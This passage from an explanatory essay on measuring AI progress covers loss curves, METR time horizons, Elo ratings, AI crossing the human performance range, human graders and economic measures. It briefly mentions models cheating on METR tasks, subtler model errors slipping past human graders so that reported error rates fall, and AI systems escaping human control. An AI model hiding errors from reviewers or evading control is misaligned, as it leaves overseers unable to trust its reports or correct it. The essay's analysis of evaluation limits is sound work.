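If abilities appear at fixed levels of loss, a developer could predict when they will appear. But Du and colleagues kept the training text, the tokenizer and the model design the same throughout, whereas a company changes all three over several years. A threshold of 2.2 on their text also can't show at what loss on OpenAI's code the same ability would appear. And someone has to find the threshold before a developer can use it to make predictions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the vertical axis of OpenAI's chart.

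Part of the problem is that loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. In "The patient is allergic to penicillin", the word "is" counts as much as "penicillin". Suppose one token in 100 requires real understanding, and a model's probability of getting it right goes from 1% to 90%. The model's average loss falls by 0.045. Raising the probability of the other 99 tokens from 40% to 42% instead lowers the average by slightly more, 0.048. The first improvement is much more important, but the two look almost the same on a loss curve. The same averaging could explain the smooth loss curve in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*.

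The way tests are marked further weakens the link between loss and test scores. Loss depends only on the probability a model gives the right token, but the mark on a multiple-choice question also depends on the probability it gives the most likely wrong answer, as it did in the jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues studied. A model that gives the right option 30% and the best wrong option 25% gets the mark, with a loss of 1.20 on that answer. A second model that gives them 40% and 45% has a lower loss, 0.92, but gets no mark. To predict test scores from loss, a forecaster would therefore also have to predict how models spread the remaining probability over particular wrong answers.

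Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, examine a related problem, which is that loss mixes accuracy with confidence. They consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions, is right a share a of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the probability 1 − γ. (This γ has nothing to do with the one in the scaling law.) Its loss is

L = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

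A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 90% of the time but 99.9% confident has a loss of 0.69, because each mistake adds so much to the loss. At that confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 93% to match the first model's loss. Ranking models by loss can therefore put a less accurate model ahead of a more accurate but overconfident one.

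Veličković and colleagues also proved a result about copying long strings of zeros and ones. For a broad class of Transformers, if a model can copy some string confidently and correctly at any length, it copies some other long strings wrongly with almost the same loss. In their experiments, the string copied correctly was all zeros, and the string copied wrongly was all zeros except for a one at the end. As the strings got longer, both a small model trained for the task and Google's Gemma 3 4B became very unlikely to produce the final one, but this mistake barely affected the average loss.

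The proof shows that such strings exist but doesn't show that they are common in ordinary text. It is also compatible with a strong general tendency for models with lower loss to be more accurate. The failure is most worrying where one token decides the outcome. For example, if a model copies a 1,000-token document and gives the correct last digit of an account number a probability of only 0.1%, that digit adds less than 0.007 to the average loss.

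## Measuring progress with the length of tasks

A model gets credit toward its time horizon only for finishing a task, so a single ruinous mistake counts in full, whereas average loss dilutes it. Time horizons are also measured in units of time, which everyone understands.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure for METR. They collected 170 tasks that a program could score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Five of them give an idea of the range:

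| Time a skilled person needs | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster |

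To find these times, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For each task, they took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours would average to 2 hours.

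METR then runs each model six times on each of the same tasks, inside a program that gives it tools, and people review suspicious runs for cheating. The time the model takes doesn't affect its horizon. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 2-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works alone for 2 hours. Each task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR regards a thousand 1-hour maths problems as a 1-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

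### Fitting the curve

METR assumes that a model's log odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian write this as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. The constants α and β are fitted separately for each model, and β is how much the log odds of success fall each time the task length doubles.

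Suppose a model completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of 4-hour tasks. Its log odds are 1.21 on the shorter tasks and −1.21 on the longer ones. Going from 15 minutes to 4 hours takes four doublings, so β is 2.42 ÷ 4, or about 0.60. The log odds reach zero, which means a 50% chance, two doublings above 15 minutes, so the model's 50% horizon is 1 hour. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, where the log odds are 1.39. A real fit uses all the tasks at once and gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

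In this example the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found. If models had a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The wider gap suggests that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI.

METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts by the same model at the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% or so they would have expected if each attempt were an independent draw from METR's curve. Someone whose model fails a task at its 50% horizon therefore can't count on a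 second attempt succeeding.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate test of reliability. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that a curve with two parameters can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, so getting better at hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Suppose the model in the example improves from 23% to 40% on the 4-hour tasks and stays at 77% on the 15-minute ones. Its 50% horizon doubles to 2 hours, but its 80% horizon drops from 12 minutes to 11, although it hasn't become worse at anything. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

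### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models from 2019 to 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best at the time, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months. They thought the trend might have sped up in 2024.

In January 2026, METR replaced the original tasks with a larger set called Time Horizon 1.1. The long-run doubling time stayed at around seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons for more recent models doubled about every 3.5 months. The ECI also sped up in 2024. The same post warns that the tasks mostly involve coding, which AI companies concentrate on.

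METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Version | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
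|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 7 months, for models since 2019 | 3.3× |
| January 2026 (Time Horizon 1.1) | 228 | 3.5 months, for recent models | 11× |
| November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks added | 3.6 months | 10× |

The doubling time has a large effect on forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from a horizon of one working week, or 40 hours, to one of 167 hours takes about 14 months if horizons double every 7 months, but about 7 months if they double every 3.6 months.

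Even people who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her forecast of 14 January 2026 for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. GPT-6 Astra later reached around 40 hours, a working week, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

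### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026 it had few left. Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks lasting 8 hours or longer, but only from 14 to 31. Cotra, who works at METR, says the human times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured.

Suppose a model completes 70% of 31 tasks that each take a person 8 hours. If the slope, β, is 0.6, the model's 50% horizon is about 21 hours. But with so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 86%, so the horizon could be between about 10 and 65 hours. The slope adds further uncertainty. If β is 0.3 and the true success rate is exactly 70%, the horizon is about 57 hours.

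METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 is even wider. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. METR could still tell from the tasks that Mythos Preview was very capable, but it could hardly measure how much better it was than Opus 4.6.

Minor decisions in the analysis also matter more for models with the longest time horizons. METR (2026) reports a mistake in its regularization penalty. Fixing it cut the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones, which changes the slope of the trend as well as its height.

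The 80% horizon takes longer to saturate than the 50% horizon. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the 80% horizon at a bit over an hour for the best public models, when the 50% horizon was already too high to measure reliably. But according to the post, relatively niche tasks will probably increasingly determine the 80% figure, which would make it a poorer guide to how well AI does software engineering or AI research.

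METR's November update includes much longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Tasks in METR's earlier data typically had four attempts each, which for a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the lengths of the new tasks are estimates. So the latest part of the curve is based on more tasks than before, but many of their positions on the horizontal axis are uncertain.

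### Equal doublings

Lewis's comparison of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 shows why few people compare time horizons in plain minutes. The two models are 1.3 doublings apart, while GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 are 6.2 apart. Counting in doublings seems much more sensible than counting in minutes, although the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes suggests that doublings aren't all equal steps either.

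METR fits a straight line through that flat stretch, which distorts the estimates for models whose horizons fall within it. Nguyen and Fithian's corrections were large for six models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates were outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. By their estimates, a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of any length.

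*BRIDGE* (2026) found a more favourable result for the same set of tasks. It estimated each task's difficulty from which models succeeded, and a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of the human time accounted for 81% of the variation. The two results are compatible because the tasks range from seconds to about 30 hours, and a line can fit that whole range well while missing a flat section in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian also found a nearly straight relationship outside that section.

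Nguyen and Fithian then calculated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly on a logarithmic axis, and more closely than their corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show ability on its tasks more accurately than it shows time horizons in minutes. The spacing of those abilities still comes from an assumed logistic curve, as it does for the ECI.

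None of this shows what happens with tasks longer than a day. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve of difficulty against task length could have new flat or steep stretches there, which a method that assumes a straight line would miss. If difficulty hardly rises between 40-hour and 400-hour tasks, a small improvement could take a model from one to the other.

### Whose minutes?

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human completion times affect the results. METR treats each task's time as exactly known, although it may come from a few people or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty throughout the analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons changed much more.

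If every recorded time is too short by a factor of two, every horizon is too short by the same factor. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the whole line down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST tasks, which make up most of the longer tasks. Those who failed might have needed much more time, so the averages probably underestimate how long the tasks take. Taking failures into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

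An error that grows with task length could still change the doubling time. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. Suppose that, as a result, Opus 4.6's horizon should be 24 hours instead of 12, while GPT-4's 4 minutes is correct. The doubling time between them would then fall from about 4.7 months to 4.1.

The length of a task also depends on whose time is measured. When Kwa and colleagues tried a small number of jobs from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor 12 hours might thus take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. METR's horizons are closer to the contractor's time, and METR advises readers to think of a new hire or freelancer rather than someone who knows the project.

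### Clean tasks and real work

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that many people who share the chart imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself rejects that inference. It says an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work, because real jobs depend on context, involve other people and often have no automatic measure of success. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several powers of ten.

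In some fields, the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR work that found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study that found a similar problem across a broad range of paid work. If a 4-hour task is no harder for AI than a 10-minute one, a time horizon is of little use as a measure of capability.

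Kwa and colleagues checked whether the trend depended on clean tasks. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. This is some reason to trust the doubling time outside the test, though they didn't rule out slower progress on the full range of tasks in a software engineer's job.

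Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that company data now contradict the trend. Naam estimated from ECI scores that the best model's METR horizon at an 80% success rate would have been 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when both figures are for the same models. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

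Part of this gap may come from the 26.7-hour figure, which METR estimated rather than measured. The 80% standard may also contribute. If one in five of the jobs that employees hand to a model is impossible or too vague, no model can reach 80% at any task length, an objection Naam discusses. The slower growth is more worrying for METR's trend, because a fixed share of impossible jobs wouldn't by itself explain the widening ratio unless the model was already close to the maximum possible score. However, the data cover only four months at one company.

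### Work without quick answers

OpenAI likewise reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. Newsroom America describes a possible reason. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success can't be defined precisely or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring, so they came from the kind of work where training is easiest.

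For its November update, METR added tasks that require more judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff scored these and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

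This progress is hard to turn into a rate. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" shows improvement but not how much, so there is no doubling time to compare with 3.6 months. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. A forecast that AI will soon run research projects from start to finish therefore needs evidence that judgement is improving as well as coding, and the horizon chart can't provide it.

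Kinniment and colleagues also present METR's own capability index, the MCI. Unlike a time horizon, an index doesn't in principle need a human completion time for every task, which becomes an advantage as tasks get too long to time. But it isn't measured in human time, the unit that made horizons easy to understand.

### Infinite horizons

People also fail more often on longer tasks, so we could measure the task length up to which a model is at least as reliable as people, instead of requiring it to succeed half the time at every length. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes this approach, and the number in its title comes from how such a measure behaves when AI approaches human reliability.

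Suppose that on 1-minute tasks a model's log odds of success are 1 higher than a person's. (Where a person succeeds half the time, that would give the model a 73% chance.) Its advantage shrinks by an amount g whenever the task length doubles. The advantage is gone after 1/g doublings, so the horizon is 2^(1/g) minutes. Now let steady progress reduce g by 0.05 a year:

| Year | g | Horizon relative to people |
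|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 32 minutes |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.7 hours |
| 2 | 0.10 | 17 hours |
| 3 | 0.05 | About 17,500 hours, or nearly nine working years |
| 4 | 0 | Infinite |

The model improved by the same amount each year, yet its horizon went from minutes to infinity in four years. In year 4 it has the same modest advantage over people at every task length, but it could still fail at many tasks. A vertical line on this chart would mean only that people are no longer more reliable than the model at any task length.

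Just before that point, tiny measurement errors change the horizon enormously. If g is 0.026, the horizon is nearly 400 billion minutes, or about 700,000 years. The post with the 444-billion-minute figure says that such estimates are very sensitive to the human results, but using stronger people for comparison moved the expected date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026. The post's main conclusion is that METR's trend at a fixed success rate probably understates how quickly AI is approaching human reliability on long tasks.

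METR's horizon can go to infinity in a similar way. Its formula puts the 50% horizon at 2^(α/β) minutes, which grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided α is positive. This would happen if a model noticed and corrected its mistakes so well that long tasks were no harder for it than short ones.

A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, however short the doubling time. So if AI comes to match people on tasks of every length, the human-relative horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point before then. METR found that an exponential fitted its horizons for models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. With the larger set of results from Time Horizon 1.1, Moss found that four growth curves fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

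Time horizons also can't distinguish between models that are more reliable than people at tasks of every length. They all have an infinite horizon, even if one can solve problems that the others can't.

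## Measuring systems near and above human level

Takeoff starts at roughly human level, but people differ so much at most tasks that "human level" covers a wide range. How long AI spends in that range affects how much warning people get. An AI that took decades to go from beginner to champion would spend years at the level of a mediocre worker, while one that took a week might be superhuman before anyone noticed that it was nearly human. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* describes this second possibility and argues against it.

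Chess has the longest record of machine performance measured against human performance. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at 800 on the Elo rating scale and an average player at 1500. A program reached about 800 in 1957. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't show who is stronger overall. AI Impacts therefore dates the end of AI's crossing of the human range to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the best human rating was 2851.

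The table adds AI Impacts' results for four other tasks.

| Task | Beginner | Top human | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of 800 (1957) | Highest human rating (2006) | 49 |
| Go | 30 kyu, a novice's rank (before 1987) | Ke Jie, the top-ranked player (2017) | Over 30 |
| Draughts | Novice players (about 1956) | Marion Tinsley, the world champion (1994) | About 38 |
| StarCraft, a video game | Someone who has just learned it (1998) | MaNa, a strong professional (2018) | About 21 |
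| ImageNet, recognising images | Median of five untrained testers (2012) | Better of two trained testers (2015) | 3 |

### Which people?

These durations depend heavily on which people define the bottom and top of the range. In Go, AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of all human players, but only about six months to cross the range of professionals. Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, notes that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

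The chess figure shrinks too if the range starts higher. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists the top programs by year, starting in 1984 with a rating of 1631, a little above the average player. Rybka came 22 years later. Much of the gap between a beginner and a champion also comes from practice, so comparing only people who had trained hard would give a narrower range.

For ImageNet, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the lower end on a test taken by its researchers and a few friends. The five testers scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. In 2012 the program AlexNet scored 84.7%, above the median tester but below the best. Counting from the best tester would therefore make the crossing shorter than three years. The upper end is also uncertain. The trained tester had an error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 images,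 and the program that passed this mark in 2015 had an error rate of 4.5%. With so few images, the margin of error on the human figure is about one percentage point either way, so the program may not have been ahead.

The rules of a test can affect a comparison with humans as much as the choice of people. Korzekwa (2020) points out in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* that AlphaStar, the program that beat MaNa, compares less well with humans if it can't give commands faster than they can. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that researchers have tested programs on some tasks only against experts, which leaves no lower end of the human range to compare with.

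### Is the human range narrow?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *My Childhood Role Model* that, in the space of possible brain designs, the distance between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the distance between the village idiot and a chimpanzee. The two humans have the same brain parts and perhaps some minor genetic differences. He thinks the difference between them looks larger to us because we deal only with other humans in everyday life, so they seem to mark the ends of the intelligence scale.

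If the effort of building AI depends on how much its design has to change, AI should cross the human range very fast. In Alexander's example, AI reaches mouse level in 2020 and chimp level in 2030, and for all we know, it could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Alexander found the argument convincing until he saw AI Impacts' evidence on chess and other tasks.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that similar designs don't imply similar performance. Human brains are nearly identical, but so are human bodies, and the fastest runners still cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Harmful mutations could explain much of the variation in intelligence. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. If people would vary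 widely in intelligence no matter how hard it is to build, the width of the human range is weak evidence of how long AI will take to cross it.

The width of the range also depends on the unit. Alexander considers the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what its body size would predict. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between chimps and humans is larger than the gap between mice and chimps if we subtract the scores (5 against 2), but smaller if we divide them (a factor of 3 against 5).

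A psychology paper from the 1960s has a similar problem. According to a comment in *how broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, the amount of practice needed to learn a task was 1,310 for chimpanzees, 760 for children aged 4 to 6, and 138 for the best humans. By subtraction, the gap between chimpanzees and children is about equal to the gap between children and the best humans (550 and 622), but by division the second gap is much larger (1.7 times and 5.5 times).

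Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot's apparent level to Einstein's. He added that the time was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. His original point that the two have similar brain designs can still hold, because it did not measure the gap in years. But the case studies undermine the inference that AI would cross the gap quickly because the brains are similar.

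Past crossings of the human range are weaker evidence about how long future crossings will take. Most were in board games, as AI Impacts acknowledges, and the number of years depends on how much money and computing power people put in. AI Impacts also warns that the historical pace is a less reliable guide if AI begins to improve itself.

A system can also spend years in the human range without ever resembling a person. Alexander suggested in 2017 that self-driving cars were already better than people at judging distances and reacting quickly, but worse at coping with ice or animals on the road, so their average fell between the worst and best drivers. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises placing minds on a single line with humans as the benchmark. At the least, the date when AI "reaches human level" depends on how much weight each skill gets.

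### Elo ratings

The Elo system predicts the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equally rated players each expect to score 50%. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent expects about 76%. With a 400-point lead, the expected score is 91%, or ten times the opponent's score, and with an 800-point lead it is 99%.

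After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant. If K is 20, a player who draws with someone rated 400 points higher gains about 8 points, while a draw between equally rated players leaves both ratings unchanged.

The scale works because odds multiply along a chain of opponents. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, uses this to estimate when AlphaGo surpassed the best human player. A version from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. If the May version had only an 11% chance of winning a game against Ke Jie, the October version's odds of beating him would be 11/89 × 89/11, which is even. If the May version's chance was higher, the October version would be favored. This assumes that strength against another program carries over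 to games against people.

Elo ratings have no true zero, but the closely related strengths in the Bradley–Terry model do. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that Elo ratings are a transformed version of these strengths, and that the odds of A beating B are A's strength divided by B's. A strength of zero therefore means losing to everyone, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent. Strength is proportional to 10^(R/400), where R is the Elo rating, so it doubles with about every 120 Elo points.

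Elo and Bradley–Terry strength give very different pictures of computer chess from 1957 to 2006. The best program gained an average of 43 Elo points a year over that period, and then 47 a year until 2020, when the top rating was 3558. The Elo curve has no visible break where programs passed people. In Bradley–Terry strength, however, half of the gain from a beginner to Rybka comes in the last 120 Elo points, which take under three years at the average pace.

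Either scale is meaningful for chess because being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it, but most work has no opponent. Lewis points out that a model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests has odds of winning of about 1,000 to 1, but isn't 1,000 times better at coding.

The odds that one model beats another depend on the contest as well as the models. Suppose one model answers 90% of maths questions correctly and another answers 92%, with independent errors. On a test of 100 questions, the better model gets the higher score about 69% of the time (counting ties as half), which corresponds to a lead of 140 Elo points. On a test of 1,000 questions with the same two models, the better one gets the higher score 94% of the time, a lead of 480 points.

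### When nobody makes mistakes

Elo ratings become hard to interpret, even in chess, once players rarely make losing mistakes. Magnus Carlsen holds the highest human rating, 2882. Against an engine (a chess program) rated 3558, the formula predicts that he would score about 2%, for example with four draws and 96 losses in 100 games. But *Giraffe* (2015) warns that ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, and that people and computers have played too few rated games against each other to connect their pools accurately. Lewis argues that engines win partly by finding superhuman moves but mostly because people eventually make a clear error and engines don't. An unbeatable engine's lead in understanding chess may therefore be smaller than its results suggest.

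Draws reduce the measured gap between two engines. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with a 100-game final. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Stockfish beat Leela by 36 wins to 21, with 43 draws. That score of 57.5 to 42.5 implies a lead of 53 Elo points. Without the draws, the lead would be 94. Stockfish won one of its games because Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, probably due to a bug.

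The organisers got even this many decisive games only by starting the engines from chosen openings, many of which favour one side, and having each engine play both sides. In the previous season's final, 47% of games still ended in draws, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). Lewis says that from the normal starting position, the weaker engine would draw endlessly with the stronger one. If the stronger engine won 2 games out of 100 and drew the other 98, it would be only 7 Elo points ahead. The chosen openings reveal more of the difference in strength, but they test the engines in positions that neither would have allowed.

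Draws also became so common in top-level correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may usually consult a computer, that Elo ratings stopped being informative. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) describes a replacement in which the chance of a draw can rise with the players' strength. How fast it rises is hard to determine. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), the share of draws between copies of Stockfish rose from 1% at a low strength setting to 16% at a higher one, but the pattern didn't reappear on different hardware with a separately written program.

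According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), researchers found a way in 2007 to guarantee at least a draw in draughts from the starting position. Two programs that use this method will draw every game against each other, so their head-to-head results can't show whether one is better at beating players who make mistakes.

### Losing the human reference points

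Most tests of AI depend on people to set, time or grade the work, and people fail at each of these tasks in a different way once AI becomes more capable than they are.

Suppose the people who write a test's answer key get 5% of the questions wrong. If a model gets 40% wrong, most of the answers the key marks as wrong are the model's mistakes. If the model gets only 1% wrong, about five in six of the answers marked as wrong are actually correct.

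Timing fails when people can't finish the task, because METR's time horizons need a human completion time. (A horizon measured relative to human reliability may have become infinite well before then.)

Grading may fail less visibly. Yudkowsky remarks that a chimp couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot, and human graders could likewise become unable to tell more capable systems apart. If a model makes a serious error in 10% of its reports and graders catch 80% of those errors, the reported error rate is 8%. If the next model makes just as many errors, but subtler ones that graders catch only 20% of the time, the reported rate drops to 2%. This looks like a fourfold improvement, even though the true rate is still 10%. Graders can also underrate a model by marking down correct answers that are too unfamiliar for them to follow.

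Human performance can also change. AI Impacts thinks the record human chess rating is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, since top players learn from them. Anyone who measures AI by its lead over the best human should therefore use the human level from a fixed date.

### Substitutes for human judges

Contests between AIs can continue at any level of ability, but they only show relative strength. If two engines improve equally, the score between them stays the same. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026) lists the results of the chess engine finals for seasons 23 to 28, in which the loser scored between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100. The 2026 final ended 59–41. These scores don't show whether the engines improved over those seasons. To measure that, someone has to save old versions and play new ones against them, as AlphaGo's developers did. Contests that people judge,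 such as rankings based on which of two answers users prefer, bring back the problem of grading.

Problems with checkable answers still provide an absolute standard. Factoring 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that it equals 83 × 97. The checker can therefore be much weaker than the solver, and nobody needs to know the answer beforehand. A computer can also check each step of a formal proof. Testers can generate larger and larger versions of these problems, so the test needn't run out of harder ones.

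Testers still need to know how hard each problem is. If no person can solve a set of problems, testers can rank their difficulty by which models solve them, but the distances between models then depend on an assumed curve, as they do in the ECI. Much valuable work also can't be checked quickly.

Open problems, which people have tried and failed to solve, give the most direct evidence that AI has passed experts at something. The answer can't be in the training data, since nobody had it. But once a problem is solved, it can't be used to test the next model in the same way, and some problems are open mainly because few people tried them. A count of solved problems should therefore be adjusted for how much effort specialists had already put into them.

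Generated problems with a reliable checker seem the best of the three for tracking steady improvement in a narrow skill, because the same standard applies to every model. Open problems are better for showing that a system has passed a human limit, and contests are most useful where the real task is competitive, as in cybersecurity.

The table compares how the main measures behave as AI reaches and passes human level. "Divergent" means a measure can go to infinity while ability is still finite.

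| Measure | Behaviour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Bounded | It can't exceed 100%, or less if the key has errors |
| ECI | Smooth | It can keep rising if people keep adding harder tests |
| Effective compute | Smooth | It makes no reference to human ability |
| Pretraining loss | Bounded | It approaches a floor set by the text |
| 50% time horizon | Smooth, possibly divergent | It needs tasks that people can time, and has no limit if long tasks become as easy as short ones |
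| Horizon relative to people | Divergent | It becomes infinite when people lose their advantage on long tasks |
| Elo rating | Smooth, then bounded in some games | Draws take over as play approaches perfection |
| Open problems solved | Delayed | The count stays near zero until AI can rival specialists |
| Revenue and productivity | Delayed | People and companies take time to adopt AI |

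## Measuring progress by economic value

Measures of economic value have no upper limit at human level, and people who disagree about what capability is can still agree on what a customer paid. But "economic value" can refer to at least four quantities, which can change at very different speeds.

| Quantity | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on paid work in tests | How often a model's work is as good as a professional's | GDPval, the Remote Labor Index |
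| Tasks that could be automated | The share of the economy's work that AI could take over | Davidson's gap between 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks |
| AI revenue | What customers pay AI companies | OpenAI's sales |
| Total output | The value of everything an economy produces | Gross domestic product (GDP) |

Nobody can directly observe the share of tasks that could be automated. Researchers usually estimate it by judging which tasks on a list of job tasks AI could do, so the estimate depends partly on when the list was written. Davidson suggests that we may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, using methods that come nowhere near automating all of them.

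### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve around human level, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly its effects grow. Revenue and output measure impact, while his 20% and 100% milestones measure capability because they count the tasks AI could readily do, whether or not anyone uses it for them.

Davidson's median forecast for capability takeoff was 3 years, but he guessed that AI's actual use would take about 10 years to rise from 20% of economic tasks to over 95%, if AI systems do what people intend. Companies are slow to adopt new technology, workers facing replacement would try to block it, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions to AI.

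Impact could also arrive suddenly if a company whose AI can do AI research keeps it for that work instead of selling it, and then releases something far better. Davidson expects impact takeoff to be faster than capability takeoff if AI systems escape human control, since human decisions about deployment would no longer slow it.

### Two tests of paid work

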